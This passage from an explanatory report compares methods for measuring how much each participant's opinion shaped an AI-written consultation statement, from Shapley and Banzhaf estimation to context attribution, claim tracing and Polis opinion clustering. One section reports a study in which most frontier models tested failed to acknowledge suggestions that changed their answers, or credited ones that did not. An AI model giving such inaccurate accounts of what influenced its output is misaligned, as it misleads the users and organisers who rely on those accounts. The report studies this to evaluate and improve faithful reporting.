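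Leave-one-out influence has the same weakness, because it relies entirely on comparisons made with nearly everyone present. With ten runs per coalition, the noise in each person's score falls to 0.022, but the true leave-one-out influence in this consultation is only 0.0004, so the scores would be nearly random.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, found a similar result when they valued the training data of an image classifier. Training a neural network involves random choices, so its accuracy varies between runs on the same data. They calculated values for 20 images in five runs that differed only in those choices. They then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values. Five of the images had wrong labels, and neither measure reliably separated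 them from the rest.

An analyst has to measure the noise in their own system, because a collective statement's score may be more or less noisy than a classifier's accuracy. Generating the full statement 50 times and scoring each version gives a reasonable estimate. Making the model always choose its most probable next word would reduce the variation between identical runs. However, adding one opinion can still change the wording arbitrarily, and the scores would no longer apply to the settings that produced the published statement.

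### The order of opinions in the prompt

A person's place in the prompt may also affect their score. This place is separate from the order of arrival in the Shapley calculation. If the analyst adds each new opinion at the end of the prompt to get the discount for reused text, every participant is in last place when their contribution is measured. If the model gives extra weight to the last opinion, the score measures how much a person changes the statement when they have that advantage.

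Shuffling the opinions afresh for each prompt removes this bias, whereas collecting more orders doesn't help because the newcomer is last in every order. With shuffling, the value function becomes the average score over all possible sequences, but the changing sequence adds noise. If this noise has a standard deviation of 0.03 per score, the number of orders required rises from 21,600 to 28,800, or 8.6 million statements.

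A better method draws two random orders for each Monte Carlo sample, one for the participants' arrival and one for their positions in the prompt. Each prompt lists the opinions of everyone who has arrived so far, arranged in the prompt order. Consecutive prompts differ only by one inserted opinion, so much of the effect of prompt order cancels when the analyst subtracts their scores. The estimate is still unbiased because each new opinion is equally likely to appear at any position in the list.

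All of this measures a person's influence averaged over possible prompts. The published statement came from one prompt, which listed the opinions in a particular order. An analyst who wants to measure influence on that statement should keep the order and delete only the absent participants' opinions, although each person's measured influence will then depend partly on their place in the list. To check whether order matters, the analyst can score 50 statements generated from the original order and 50 from shuffled orders. If the scores vary clearly more among the shuffled ones, order affects the result.

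### Reducing the number of statements

*Reversed pairs* use each random order twice, forwards and backwards. A person who comes early in one comes late in the other, which tends to balance a large contribution against a small one. For A and B, who both want the bus lane, one pair gives the exact answer of 1/2 each, because A is ahead of B in one direction and behind in the other. The method adds no bias. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) compared it with other methods for crediting the sources of AI search answers.

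Pairing each order with its reverse helps much less when many people share a request. With three supporters, a reversed pair has half the variance of two unrelated orders. With 300 supporters, the reduction is under 1%, because a supporter who isn't first in one direction is very unlikely to be first in the other. Reversing an order also doesn't reduce generation noise.

*Stratified sampling* divides coalitions into groups, usually by size, and samples each group separately. The Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so the analyst averages the results across sizes. This removes the error from a person joining too many small or large coalitions by chance. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) proves that, with the best division of samples between sizes, the variance is never greater than that of random orders. *Improving polynomial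 estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, by Castro Cantalejo, Gómez González and colleagues, reports average gains of around 30%.

To divide the samples well, the analyst needs to know which coalition sizes have the most variable contributions. Maleki and colleagues assumed only that a coalition's score lies between two multiples of its size, so the possible range of contributions grows with coalition size. With 300 people, their rule takes about 45 times as many samples from the largest coalitions as from the smallest. For a score of the kind Tamine and colleagues studied, the analyst should instead take more samples from small coalitions, where contributions are largest and most variable.

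Stratifying separately for each person also takes twice as many statements per contribution. A separately drawn coalition requires two new statements, while a random order requires only one because the previous statement serves as the comparison. The extra statements would outweigh a 30% gain. The analyst can avoid them by rotating a random order, moving the first person to the end each time until everyone has occupied every position once. Each rotation is, on its own, a uniformly random order, so the estimate stays unbiased. However, the same people follow one another throughout the cycle, so the next cycle should start from a new random order.

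*Truncation* reduces the number of statements needed by stopping an order early. Ghorbani and Zou, who proposed it in 2019 for valuing training data, stop once the score is close enough to the full group's and record zero for everyone later in the order. This can bias the estimates against the very people an organiser might want to identify. Suppose a coverage score gives 0.05 for each of 20 requests. Only one resident asks for longer library hours, and the other 299 people divide about evenly among the other 19 requests. If the analyst stops when the score is within 0.05 of the full score, orders end after about a fifth of the participants, which saves about 80% of the statements. But the library request is usually the one still missing. Its supporter gets zero in about 80% of the orders, and their estimated value falls from 0.05 to about 0.01.

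Generation noise makes truncation even less reliable, because a single score that lands near the target by chance can end an order too soon. Requiring several consecutive scores near the target reduces this risk but doesn't help the library supporter.

*Kernel SHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values with a regression instead of by sampling orders of participants. The analyst scores a sample of coalitions, then fits a model in which each participant adds a fixed amount to the score whenever they are present. Very small and very large coalitions get more weight in the fit. With the right weights and every possible coalition, the fitted amounts equal the Shapley values exactly, even when participants' real effects depend on who else is present. With only a sample of coalitions, the estimates can have a small bias, which disappears as the sample grows.

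The regression estimates 300 amounts, so it needs at least about 300 different coalitions, and many more when the scores are noisy. An analyst with fewer has to add an assumption, such as that most participants have no influence. Patel and colleagues found Kernel SHAP the strongest general-purpose approximation they tested, though its quality depended on how many subsets they sampled and which ones. Ye and Yoganarasimhan tried Kernel SHAP, random orders and truncation on product reviews. They think all three do poorly because they don't account for similarities between texts.

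*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) takes most of each estimate from a fitted regression model and uses sampling to correct the model's errors. In tests with fewer than 30 players, a version that fitted decision trees was often several orders of magnitude more accurate than competing methods. The advantage was greatest when the researchers added little noise to the scores, so it may be much smaller for AI-written statements.

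When participants are added in a random order, each statement's score affects the estimates of only two people, the one just added and the one added next. Other methods use each score to update everyone's estimate. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (2023) does this by comparing, size by size, the average score of coalitions that include a person with the average of those that don't. For a fixed number of scores, the method's error bound grows only with the logarithm of $n$, provided that the variation within each size stays bounded.

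Jia and colleagues reuse scores differently, in a method they call group testing. They score random coalitions, estimate the difference in value between each pair of participants, and then find individual values that fit those differences and add up to the total. For $n$ participants, the number of scores needed grows as $n(\log n)^2$, compared with $n^2 \log n$ for random orders. Even so, group testing may not reduce the number needed for 300 people. With a score range of 1, a 5% failure probability and a root-mean-square error of 0.001, their formulas give about 10 billion statements for group testing and 5.6 billion for random orders.

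### Banzhaf values

Wang and Jia responded to noise by changing the quantity they estimate. The *Banzhaf value* averages a person's marginal contribution over all coalitions of the other participants, giving each coalition equal weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The Shapley value gives each coalition *size* equal weight, so the single coalition of all the other participants counts as much as all the coalitions of 150 put together. An error in a heavily weighted coalition's score can therefore distort the values a lot. Wang and Jia defined a safety margin as the smallest disturbance to the scores that could reverse the ranking of two clearly different contributors. They proved that the Banzhaf value, which gives every coalition equal weight, has the largest margin among all measures that meet Shapley's conditions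 other than efficiency. In their test with 20 images, the rankings of Banzhaf values in different runs had an average correlation of 0.856.

The Banzhaf value also has a simple estimator. The analyst draws random coalitions, tossing a coin to decide whether each participant is included, and scores each coalition. A participant's estimated value is the average score of the coalitions that include them minus the average score of those that don't. Each score is used in the estimates for all 300 participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, reaching a standard error of 0.0005 takes 40,000 statements, compared with 6.5 million for Shapley values.

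That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Banzhaf values are often smaller. Nearly all coalitions drawn by coin toss contain between 125 and 175 of the 300 people. In the consultation where contributions shrink as $0.11/k$, each person's Banzhaf value is about 0.0007 instead of 0.0033. Measuring it with the same *relative* precision takes about 800,000 statements, which is still an eighth of the Shapley figure.

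Repetition is a more serious problem. If ten residents ask for a bus lane and a coverage score gives one point for it, each has a Shapley value of 1/10. A resident changes a coalition's score only if the other nine are absent, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the ten together get about 0.02 points. With 100 supporters, the values are practically zero. Banzhaf values therefore bring back the main fault of leave-one-out influence by giving almost no credit for widely shared requests.

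Wang and Jia reasonably argue that efficiency, the requirement that values add up to the total, matters little when the aim is to rank training data. But even for that task, when they used the values to find wrongly labelled examples in 13 datasets, Banzhaf values did better than Shapley values on eight, equally well on one and worse on four. A consultation dividing credit for a statement needs the shares to add up to something meaningful, and it will contain many people who agree with each other. Banzhaf values better suit an analyst looking for unusual contributions who doesn't mind missing common ones.

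### What a smaller sample can show

Finding a few very influential people takes relatively few orders. Suppose one participant has a Shapley value of 0.05, fifteen times the average. With generation noise included, 100 orders give a standard error of 0.007, so this person's estimate should be about six standard errors above the average. Among 300 people, chance errors will usually stay within four standard errors. The 100 orders require 30,000 statements and cost about $960 on Sol.

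The analyst can then sample further contributions for only the people on the shortlist, using fresh orders for the final estimates because people often reach the top of a noisy list partly through luck and their initial scores tend to be too high. Jia and colleagues also describe a method that needs fewer evaluations when only a few participants have significant values, provided that adding someone never lowers the score. An analyst who relies on it needs some reason to believe that influence is concentrated among a few participants.

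Averages over large groups also need few sampled orders. Suppose 100 of the 300 participants support the bus lane and the analyst wants their average individual value. When two supporters arrive one after the other, the noise that raises one person's credit lowers the next person's by the same amount, so it cancels within the group. Most of the remaining noise averages out over the 100 people. If their contributions otherwise vary independently, about 150 orders give a standard error of 0.0005 for the average, compared with the 21,600 needed to estimate each person's value that precisely.

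Ranking everyone takes far more samples. As Wang and Jia point out, if every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth, two people are certain to be ranked correctly relative to each other only if their values differ by at least $2\varepsilon$. Suppose the true values of 300 participants are spread evenly from 0 to 0.0067, so that neighbours in the ranking differ by about 0.00002. With generation noise, getting all 300 estimates within 0.001 takes about 77,000 orders, or 23 million statements, and even then two people must be about 90 places apart to be sure of being ranked correctly. Separating neighbours would take about 8,000 times as many statements.

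## Can influence be estimated without regenerating the statement?

Monte Carlo estimates are noisy and take a lot of computation, mainly because they require regenerating the statement. An analyst can avoid much of this by working from the published statement. One approach is to measure how much less probable its exact wording becomes when an opinion is removed from the prompt. Another is to split the statement into claims and judge how well each opinion supports each claim. The approach that takes the least computation is to ask the model which opinions it used. These approaches measure different things, so the same person can score highly on one and zero on another.

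### The probability of the published wording

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. From these probabilities, an analyst can calculate how likely the model was to produce a particular text, including one that already exists. If $y$ is the published statement and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, fixed-statement scoring uses the value function

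$$v(S) = \log P(y \mid S) = \sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, S).$$

Suppose the sentence asking for longer library hours has a probability of 0.2 when the prompt contains everyone's opinion and 0.002 when C's is missing. C's leave-one-out influence on that sentence is $\ln(0.2/0.002)$, or about 4.6. Removing A might lower the probability of the bus-lane sentence only from 0.2 to 0.19, because B still asks for the lane, so A's influence is about 0.05. Leave-one-out therefore still has a problem with repeated requests when the text is fixed. Shapley values can use the same score, but the logarithm gives a lot of weight to small coalitions. A statement that reflects 300 people is extremely improbable when the prompt contains only two of them, and a rise in probability from $10^{-60}$ to $10^{-50}$ counts as much as a rise from $10^{-10}$ to 1.

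The main benefit is avoiding generation noise, since the same text and prompt give essentially the same probability every time. In the earlier Monte Carlo example, noise raised the number of orders from 1,600 to 21,600. Each coalition costs only slightly less to evaluate. For leave-one-out with 300 people, the analyst saves only the cost of writing, which was $0.60 of the $18.60 bill on GPT-6 Sol. The analyst also needs access to the probabilities of a supplied text, which a service that returns only finished text doesn't provide.

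Fixed-statement scoring picks up small changes in wording that embeddings can miss. If removing A lowers the probability of "should" from 0.9 to 0.6 and makes "could" more likely, the score falls by 0.4. But it also picks up changes that don't matter. Suppose the baker wrote "vans", another resident wrote "lorries", and the statement says "vans". Without the baker, the model might make the same request but write "lorries". The published wording would then be much less probable, and the baker would get credit for influencing the statement when only the noun had changed.

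Scoring a single sentence can miss a participant's influence. If the statement opens by mentioning loading bays, a later sentence about their hours is fairly probable even without the baker's opinion, because the model predicts it from the opening sentence. Most of his influence is then on the opening sentence, so an analyst who scores only the later one will miss it. In the Habermas Machine, probabilities also cover only the drafting of candidate statements, not the election among them.

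### Shortcuts for many removals

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces separate removals with a regression. The method includes or drops each source at random, records the log-probability of the fixed text (strictly its log-odds, which are almost identical for a long text), and repeats this for many random coalitions. It then fits the model

$$\log P(y \mid S) \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

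where $x_i$ is 1 if source $i$ is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. The fitting procedure penalises the total size of the weights $w_i$, which sets most of them to exactly zero. If only a few sources matter, this sparse model can find them from far fewer scored prompts than there are sources.

That works for the baker, the only person who mentioned delivery vans, but it works poorly for common requests. Random coalitions nearly always include someone who asked for the bus lane, so the regression has almost no data on what happens without any of its supporters. Removing the penalty wouldn't help, because the fitted weights would then be estimates of Banzhaf values, which have the same weakness.

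AttriBoT, by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, reduces the computation needed for leave-one-out scores. It stores the model's work on text that several prompts share, and it can compute the scores with a smaller model than the one that wrote the text. It also removes large blocks first, then examines individual pieces only within the blocks that matter. With 300 opinions in 15 blocks of 20, an analyst who finds two important blocks needs 15 + 40 = 55 removals instead of 300. TracLLM (2025) searches long prompts similarly, repeatedly splitting the highest-scoring segments into smaller ones. Both searches can miss the bus lane if its supporters are spread across blocks, because removing any one block leaves many other supporters in the prompt.

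Influence can also be estimated from attention weights, the numbers inside a model that control how much each earlier token contributes to the processing of the current one. A single run produces weights for every opinion, but a large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Mądry therefore use removals on training examples to learn which parts of the attention mechanism predict real effects. Once trained, their method needs no removals for a new text.

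These methods can predict changes in probability well. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) tested several of them in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, using three open models, two question-answering datasets and a set of news summaries. They scored how closely the predicted effects of removing random parts of the prompt matched the actual effects, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. ContextCite scored between 0.77 and 0.97, AttriBoT between 0.75 and 0.94, and TracLLM between 0.64 and 0.82. Trinh and colleagues caution that this test favours methods that themselves work by removing text and measuring probabilities.

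### A number of runs that does not grow with the consultation

None of these shortcuts guarantees accurate scores. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove such a guarantee for leave-one-out scores in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, and the number of model calls required doesn't depend on the number of inputs.

Their method gives each opinion a dial $w_i$, where 0 leaves the opinion fully present and 1 removes it. The dials act on the model's attention, so settings between 0 and 1 leave an opinion partly present. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train models, then calculates the slope of the score with respect to every dial at once, using about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. If the score changed in a straight line as each dial turned, these slopes would be enough to calculate every leave-one-out value.

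The score usually curves as the dials turn, however, and a Taylor expansion describes the curve with higher-order terms. Second-order terms cover pairs of opinions, third-order terms cover triples, and so on. With 300 opinions there are 27 million third-order entries, too many to calculate one by one. Liaw and colleagues instead choose random settings of all the dials and calculate how the slopes change in each of those directions. From these "sketches", they estimate the part of each higher-order term that matters for removing one person. The algorithm then removes the opinions with the least reliable estimates one at a time and calculates the score exactly each time.

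The guarantee rests on an assumption they call *stability*. Let $T^{(r)}$ be the collection of all order-$r$ terms and let $\|T^{(r)}\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of their squares. Stability requires

$$\|T^{(r)}\|_F \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r} \quad \text{for every } B > 0 \text{ and } r \ge 1,$$

where $\alpha(B)$ doesn't grow with the number of opinions. Higher-order terms must therefore shrink quickly. Because the sum covers everyone, stability also limits how many participants can have large terms, so the algorithm has only a limited number of difficult cases to score exactly, however large the consultation is.

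For an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, the number of calls is

$$O\left(\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right).$$

Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do substantially better. But the $O$ notation hides large constant factors. With the settings in the proof, $\varepsilon = 1/16$ and a 95% chance of success require about 14,500 sketches and 362 exact removals. When $n$ is the smaller number, the algorithm does $n$ exact removals instead, so 300 people would take 300 removals. At these settings, the algorithm saves model calls only in consultations with more than about 15,000 participants. Each sketch also takes more computation than an ordinary scoring run.

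Far fewer sketches might be enough in practice, but the published test is too small to show this. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, twelve short passages and a question about a coating that turns blue when heated. Only the seventh passage contained the answer. They scored its removal exactly, then applied the sketches to the other eleven passages, using eight sketches in each of 128 trials. The higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires, but this result excludes the most influential passage. They call the experiments "extremely minimal" and note that removing all twelve passages one by one may be faster.

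In a consultation, unlike in this task, many opinions can affect the same sentence. The organiser would also need an open-weight model, one whose parameters can be downloaded, because the method requires gradients. If a commercial model wrote the statement, an open model could be used in its place, but the scores would describe how the open model responds to the opinions.

### Which opinions support each claim?

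Patel and colleagues designed MaxShapley to divide credit among the web pages behind an AI search answer. It uses only the question, the answer and the sources, so it works with any model. For a consultation, a language model would split the published statement into claims, such as "there should be a bus lane" and "the library should open later", then score how well each opinion supports each claim. In Patel and colleagues' prompt, 0 means no support, 0.3 minimal support, 0.7 substantial support and 1 complete support.

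Let $s_{ij}$ be the support that opinion $i$ gives claim $j$, and let $w_j$ be the claim's weight. A coalition's value is

$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i \in S} s_{ij},$$

with a maximum of 0 for the empty coalition. Each claim counts only the best support that anyone in the coalition provides. Because Shapley values are linear, the analyst can calculate them for each claim separately and add the results. For one claim, sort the scores from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(n)}$ and set $s_{(0)} = 0$. The person in position $r$ receives

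$$\phi_{(r)} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \frac{s_{(\ell)} - s_{(\ell-1)}}{n - \ell + 1}.$$

Suppose three people support a claim with scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The formula cuts the highest score, 0.9, into slices and divides each slice among the people whose scores reach it.

| Slice of the score | Who shares it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | all three | 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | the people with 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.150 |
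| 0.5 to 0.9 | the person with 0.9 | 0.400 |

Their totals are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617, which add up to 0.9. These are exact Shapley values because, when people join the coalition in a random order, the first person whose score reaches a slice adds that slice to the coalition's value, and everyone whose score reaches it is equally likely to be first.

For 300 people and 20 claims, this requires 6,000 pairwise judgements, and a laptop can do the remaining arithmetic almost instantly. Putting one opinion and all 20 claims in each prompt reduces the number of calls to 300. If each prompt is 600 tokens and each reply is a list of scores of about 100 tokens, the calls cost about $0.66 in total on Sol. Adding a two-sentence explanation for each score, as in Patel and colleagues' prompt, would cost about $3 more. The cost grows in proportion to the number of participants.

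The analyst could also make 20 calls, each with one claim and all 300 opinions, but an opinion's place in the list might then affect its score. In a small test with Claude Haiku 3.5, Patel and colleagues found that MaxShapley identified relevant sources better when those sources came first than when the order was random.

The researchers tested MaxShapley on about 100 questions from each of three question-answering datasets, HotPotQA, MuSiQUE and MS MARCO, with six sources per question. Two people marked which sources were relevant. The researchers then measured the overlap between those sources and MaxShapley's top-ranked ones, dividing the number of sources in both lists by the number in at least one. With the small model GPT-4.1 nano, the overlap was 0.88 on MuSiQUE. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed to compute exact Shapley values, while Kernel SHAP needed about 15 times as many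 tokens as MaxShapley for similar quality.

Agreement with exact Shapley values was weaker. The rank correlation was above 0.5 on HotPotQA and MuSiQUE, which Patel and colleagues class as strong, and moderate on MS MARCO, where the sources were messier. Kernel SHAP used four to nine times as many tokens to match these correlations. The exact values are an imperfect standard, because calculating them means regenerating an answer for each coalition and having a language model grade it. In one case, two answers with the same meaning received grades of 0.3 and 1.0, and both grades stayed the same across ten runs. Judging one source against one claim avoids regenerating and grading answers.

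No experiment here involved hundreds of people with overlapping views, and several features of the method matter more in that setting. How the model splits the statement into claims affects everyone's credit. If all claims have equal weight and the model divides the bus-lane request into "a bus lane", "on Mill Road" and "by next summer", that request earns three times as much credit as the library request. Patel and colleagues use another prompt to filter out repetitive claims. Omitting it changed the average overlap with human labels by 0.02 to 0.13, depending on the dataset.

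Using the maximum can also understate people's influence on a compromise. The rush-hour bus lane, for example, combined the commuter's and the shopkeeper's requests. If each opinion gives the proposal a support score of 0.5, the maximum is also 0.5, so each person gets 0.25. With regeneration, the analyst might find that the proposal appears only when both opinions are present, in which case each person would get 0.5.

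Each person gets less credit when more people make the same point, as with the coverage score in the bus-lane example, but Patel and colleagues describe a variant that can give a claim more value when more people support it. When $t$ people fully support a claim, its value becomes $1 + \lambda(t-1)$ instead of 1. With 100 supporters, each person gets 0.01 if $\lambda = 0$ and 1 if $\lambda = 1$. Changing $\lambda$ requires no new judgements, so an organiser can publish the scores for both settings.

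The support scores are useful even without the Shapley calculation. If none of the 300 opinions scores above 0.1 for a claim, the model may have made the claim up, which is the problem that worried Tessler and colleagues. If a person's opinion scores below 0.3 on every claim, the statement probably doesn't represent what they wrote. People can check this by reading only that opinion and the short statement, so the scores are also useful in an appeal.

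### Asking the model what it used

An organiser could tell the model to put participant numbers after each sentence, or to finish with a list of the opinions it relied on. This requires only a few more tokens, but the model can produce a plausible list even if those opinions did not affect its answer.

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared such reports with what models did when the information was missing. They asked models trivia and common-misconception questions, included a user's suggested answer, and told each model to end with a line naming any information its answer depended on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it was included, but in at most one of the four runs without it. It counted as non-influential if the model didn't adopt it,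 or gave the same answer in at least three of those four runs.

Nine of the eleven frontier models that Zhou and colleagues tested acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 55% and 23%. Zhou and colleagues summarise each model with balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. Guessing scores 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

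Training can improve these reports considerably. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, fine-tunes a model on its own answers after correcting the final line to match the results of runs without the suggestion. On questions not used in training, balanced accuracy for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the other three open models reached 0.85 to 0.90. Training the model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning worked less well, scoring 0.74 on the reasoning but only 0.50 on the final answer, which is the part a user reads.

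A consultation is much harder than this. When prompts contained two pieces of information pointing to different answers, CREDIT's balanced accuracy was between 0.75 and 0.79. When the influential piece was another AI's answer, the two Qwen models acknowledged it only 8% to 9% of the time. Training Qwen3-8B on user suggestions alone made its reports about other kinds of information worse. A model trained on trivia therefore seems unlikely to give accurate reports about 300 opinions on a bus lane.

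Even low error rates cause problems when few people have individual influence. Suppose 15 of the 300 participants would each change the statement if they were removed. CREDIT's version of Qwen3-8B omitted 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14% of the others. At those rates, a report would name about 13 of the 15 influential people and 40 of the remaining 285, so three-quarters of the names would be wrong. At GPT-5.5's error rates, nearly nine-tenths would be wrong.

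An organiser could instead train a model on consultations, with labels made by regenerating the statement without each participant. Groups of five would keep this manageable, because each group needs five extra statements, or more if the analyst repeats runs to reduce noise. It is unknown whether what the model learned would carry over to groups of 300. The labels would also be harder to define than in the trivia experiments, where each piece of information supported one short answer, because an opinion can affect a statement's content, emphasis and wording in several places.

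Citations have a related weakness, since a citation usually indicates that a source supports a sentence, whether or not it influenced the wording. The SelfCite method (2025) trains models by rewarding them for citing text whose removal lowers the probability of the answer. This brings citations closer to measuring influence, but Trinh and colleagues point out that the reward is low whenever the model could have produced the answer from its training.

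### Support is not cause

Trinh and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which identifies the sources that affected an output, from *corroborative* attribution, which identifies the sources that support it. MaxShapley is corroborative. In the example where the model proposes a bus lane without reading any opinions, A and B fully support the claim and each receive half the credit, although neither caused it.

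Zhou and colleagues' data show that agreement is a better guide to influence when the model was unlikely to give the same answer anyway. They tried a rule that credits a suggestion with influence whenever the model's answer matches it. The rule's overall balanced accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.89, because many of the suggestions were wrong and models rarely gave those answers without the suggestion. When the suggestion was correct, the Qwen models might have given the same answer anyway, and the rule did little better than guessing. By analogy, a close match between the statement and the baker's remark about delivery vans is fairly good evidence that he influenced it. A match on "traffic is a concern" is weak evidence, because a model would probably write that about almost any town.

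Fixed-statement scores measure a causal effect, but a low score can mean either that an opinion was irrelevant or that the model would have written the same thing without it. To separate these cases, Trinh and colleagues trained models on some of the documents in a cybersecurity collection. They then gave each model questions with six passages, three from the training documents and three from documents it hadn't seen. They compared how the passages ranked before and after training, on a scale where identical rankings score 1. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, depending on the model and method, while two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM tended to fall after training.

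Trinh and colleagues treat this as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer should keep its score. For leave-one-out influence, lower scores can be correct, since a passage makes less difference when the model has already learned its contents. But this means that influence depends on the model as well as the opinion. If a council switched to a newer model that had learned more about the town, a resident's influence could fall even though she wrote the same words.

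The researchers also tried to use the attribution scores to tell which passages came from the training documents. For some methods, they included a comparison with a prompt that had no passages. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so a low score doesn't reliably show that the model already had the information.

Omitted opinions create a different problem for claim tracing. If the statement doesn't mention longer library hours, no claim matches C's opinion, so C scores zero. That might be right, but people can also influence a statement by keeping something out of it. Suppose the model would have recommended closing the high street to cars, but dropped the idea because one resident objected. She affected the text more than most people did, yet no sentence in it reflects her objection. MaxShapley and citations cannot detect this influence. Fixed-statement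 scoring can in principle, because without her opinion the model is more likely to recommend the closure and less likely to produce the published text.

A small amount of regeneration can test whether the opinions that support a claim also caused it to appear. The analyst can generate 20 statements without any opinions, which costs about four cents on Sol, and check which of the published claims appear. This identifies the claims the model makes by default, but a default claim can still depend on a participant. For example, if nearly everyone wrote about buses, the model might have kept its usual sentence about housing only because one resident raised the subject.

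For each claim, the analyst can therefore remove everyone whose opinion supports it and regenerate the statement from the rest. Testing 20 claims with ten runs each means generating 200 statements, which costs about $12. If the claim usually disappears, its supporters caused it together. The model may have written it by default or inferred it from other opinions if it usually remains. For the bus lane, this test detects influence that removing one supporter at a time would miss, but it doesn't give a separate figure for each supporter.

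## What changes when opinion groups are the units?

An analyst can sort all participants into a few opinion groups and measure what each group contributed, which extends the removal of a claim's supporters together to the whole consultation. With only a few groups, it is practical to regenerate the statement without each one, but the scores then depend on how participants are grouped.

### How Polis forms groups

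Polis sorts people by their votes. The software builds a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It enters 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.

Many cells are empty because people stop voting before they have seen every comment. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations. In the more open-ended ones, where the list of comments kept growing, the median participant voted on 15% of the comments available to them. The software fills each empty cell with the average vote on that comment. If 60 people agree, 30 disagree and 10 pass, everyone who didn't vote gets 0.3.

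*Principal component analysis* (PCA) then turns the table into a two-dimensional map by finding the two directions along which participants differ most and plotting everyone on them. In the median conversation in Gelauff's data, which had 128 comments, each participant is first a point in 128 dimensions. People who cast few votes land near the centre because their rows are mostly averages. To correct for this, the software multiplies each person's distance from the centre by $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of comments and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on seven of 128 comments, the factor is 4.3, so a few votes can decide which group they join.

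Polis finds the groups using *k-means clustering*. The algorithm starts with $K$ centres, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis first forms 100 small clusters, which makes the map quicker to update, and then combines them into two to five opinion groups. It chooses the number of groups that gives the best silhouette coefficient, a measure of how much closer people are to their own group than to the others. To keep the display from changing constantly, Polis switches to a new number only after it has scored best four times in a row.

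Because the algorithm's search for the number of groups starts at two, it will normally divide even a town whose residents agree about nearly everything. Polis reported two groups in 85 of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had a count, and five groups in only three. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), a study that covers a Taiwanese consultation on AI regulation, gives an example with five groups.

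Some participants don't belong to any group. Polis leaves out people who cast fewer than seven votes. Its developers call this cutoff a "magic number" in the Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* and add that it is sometimes stricter. The Polis developer jucor (2026) gave the exact threshold as seven votes or the total number of comments, whichever is smaller, in *IGNORE -- crash from spr#2495*, a code proposal from March 2026 that a crashed tool had filed by accident. Votes on comments that moderators later reject count towards the seven, although the clustering ignores them. The proposal corrected a stricter rule in a new version of the software, and the correction raised the number of people included in one conversation from 428 to 441.

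The cutoff could exclude many people. In Gelauff's data, a quarter of participants cast six or fewer votes in their first session, and only about 8.5% came back for another. Some people who cast so few votes still qualify because they had voted on every comment available at the time.

Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects to the method because PCA was not designed for yes-or-no data and k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. He points to *fair clustering* algorithms, some of which aim to represent people's attitudes more fairly. Polis's developers acknowledge in the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* that k-means finds only a limited range of patterns, but they value it for being predictable and easy to interpret.

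### Grouping by votes or by text

Many consultations collect written replies but no votes. An analyst can convert each reply to an embedding and cluster the embeddings, but the resulting groups may reflect what people wrote about more than which side they took. "We need a bus lane on Mill Road" and "We don't need a bus lane on Mill Road" share most of their words, so the people who wrote them could easily be put in the same group. Long replies are also difficult, because a reply about buses, parking and the library gets one embedding that blends all three.

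Votes avoid both problems. The Computational Democracy Project's *Polis Opinion Matrix* confirms that the clustering involves no language processing, so people's spelling, vocabulary and choice of language don't affect which group they're put in. However, votes don't record reasons. *Sorting a Public?* examines a Taiwanese consultation on legalising Uber, in which the algorithm divided participants into supporters and opponents. The researchers found more nuanced positions in the comments, and openings for dialogue that the two-way split hid.

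Votes can contain errors too. When someone submits a comment, Polis records an agree vote from them, on the assumption that they agree with it. Gelauff used participants' other votes to predict their views on their own comments, and the prediction was negative for 18.5% of the comments he could test. Some of these predictions will be wrong, but people may also submit comments they don't agree with to see how others react.

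Some tools cluster comments instead of people, as *Polis 2.0 Pipeline* does. This helps organise a report by topic, but one participant may have written comments on several topics, so the clusters don't sort participants into separate groups.

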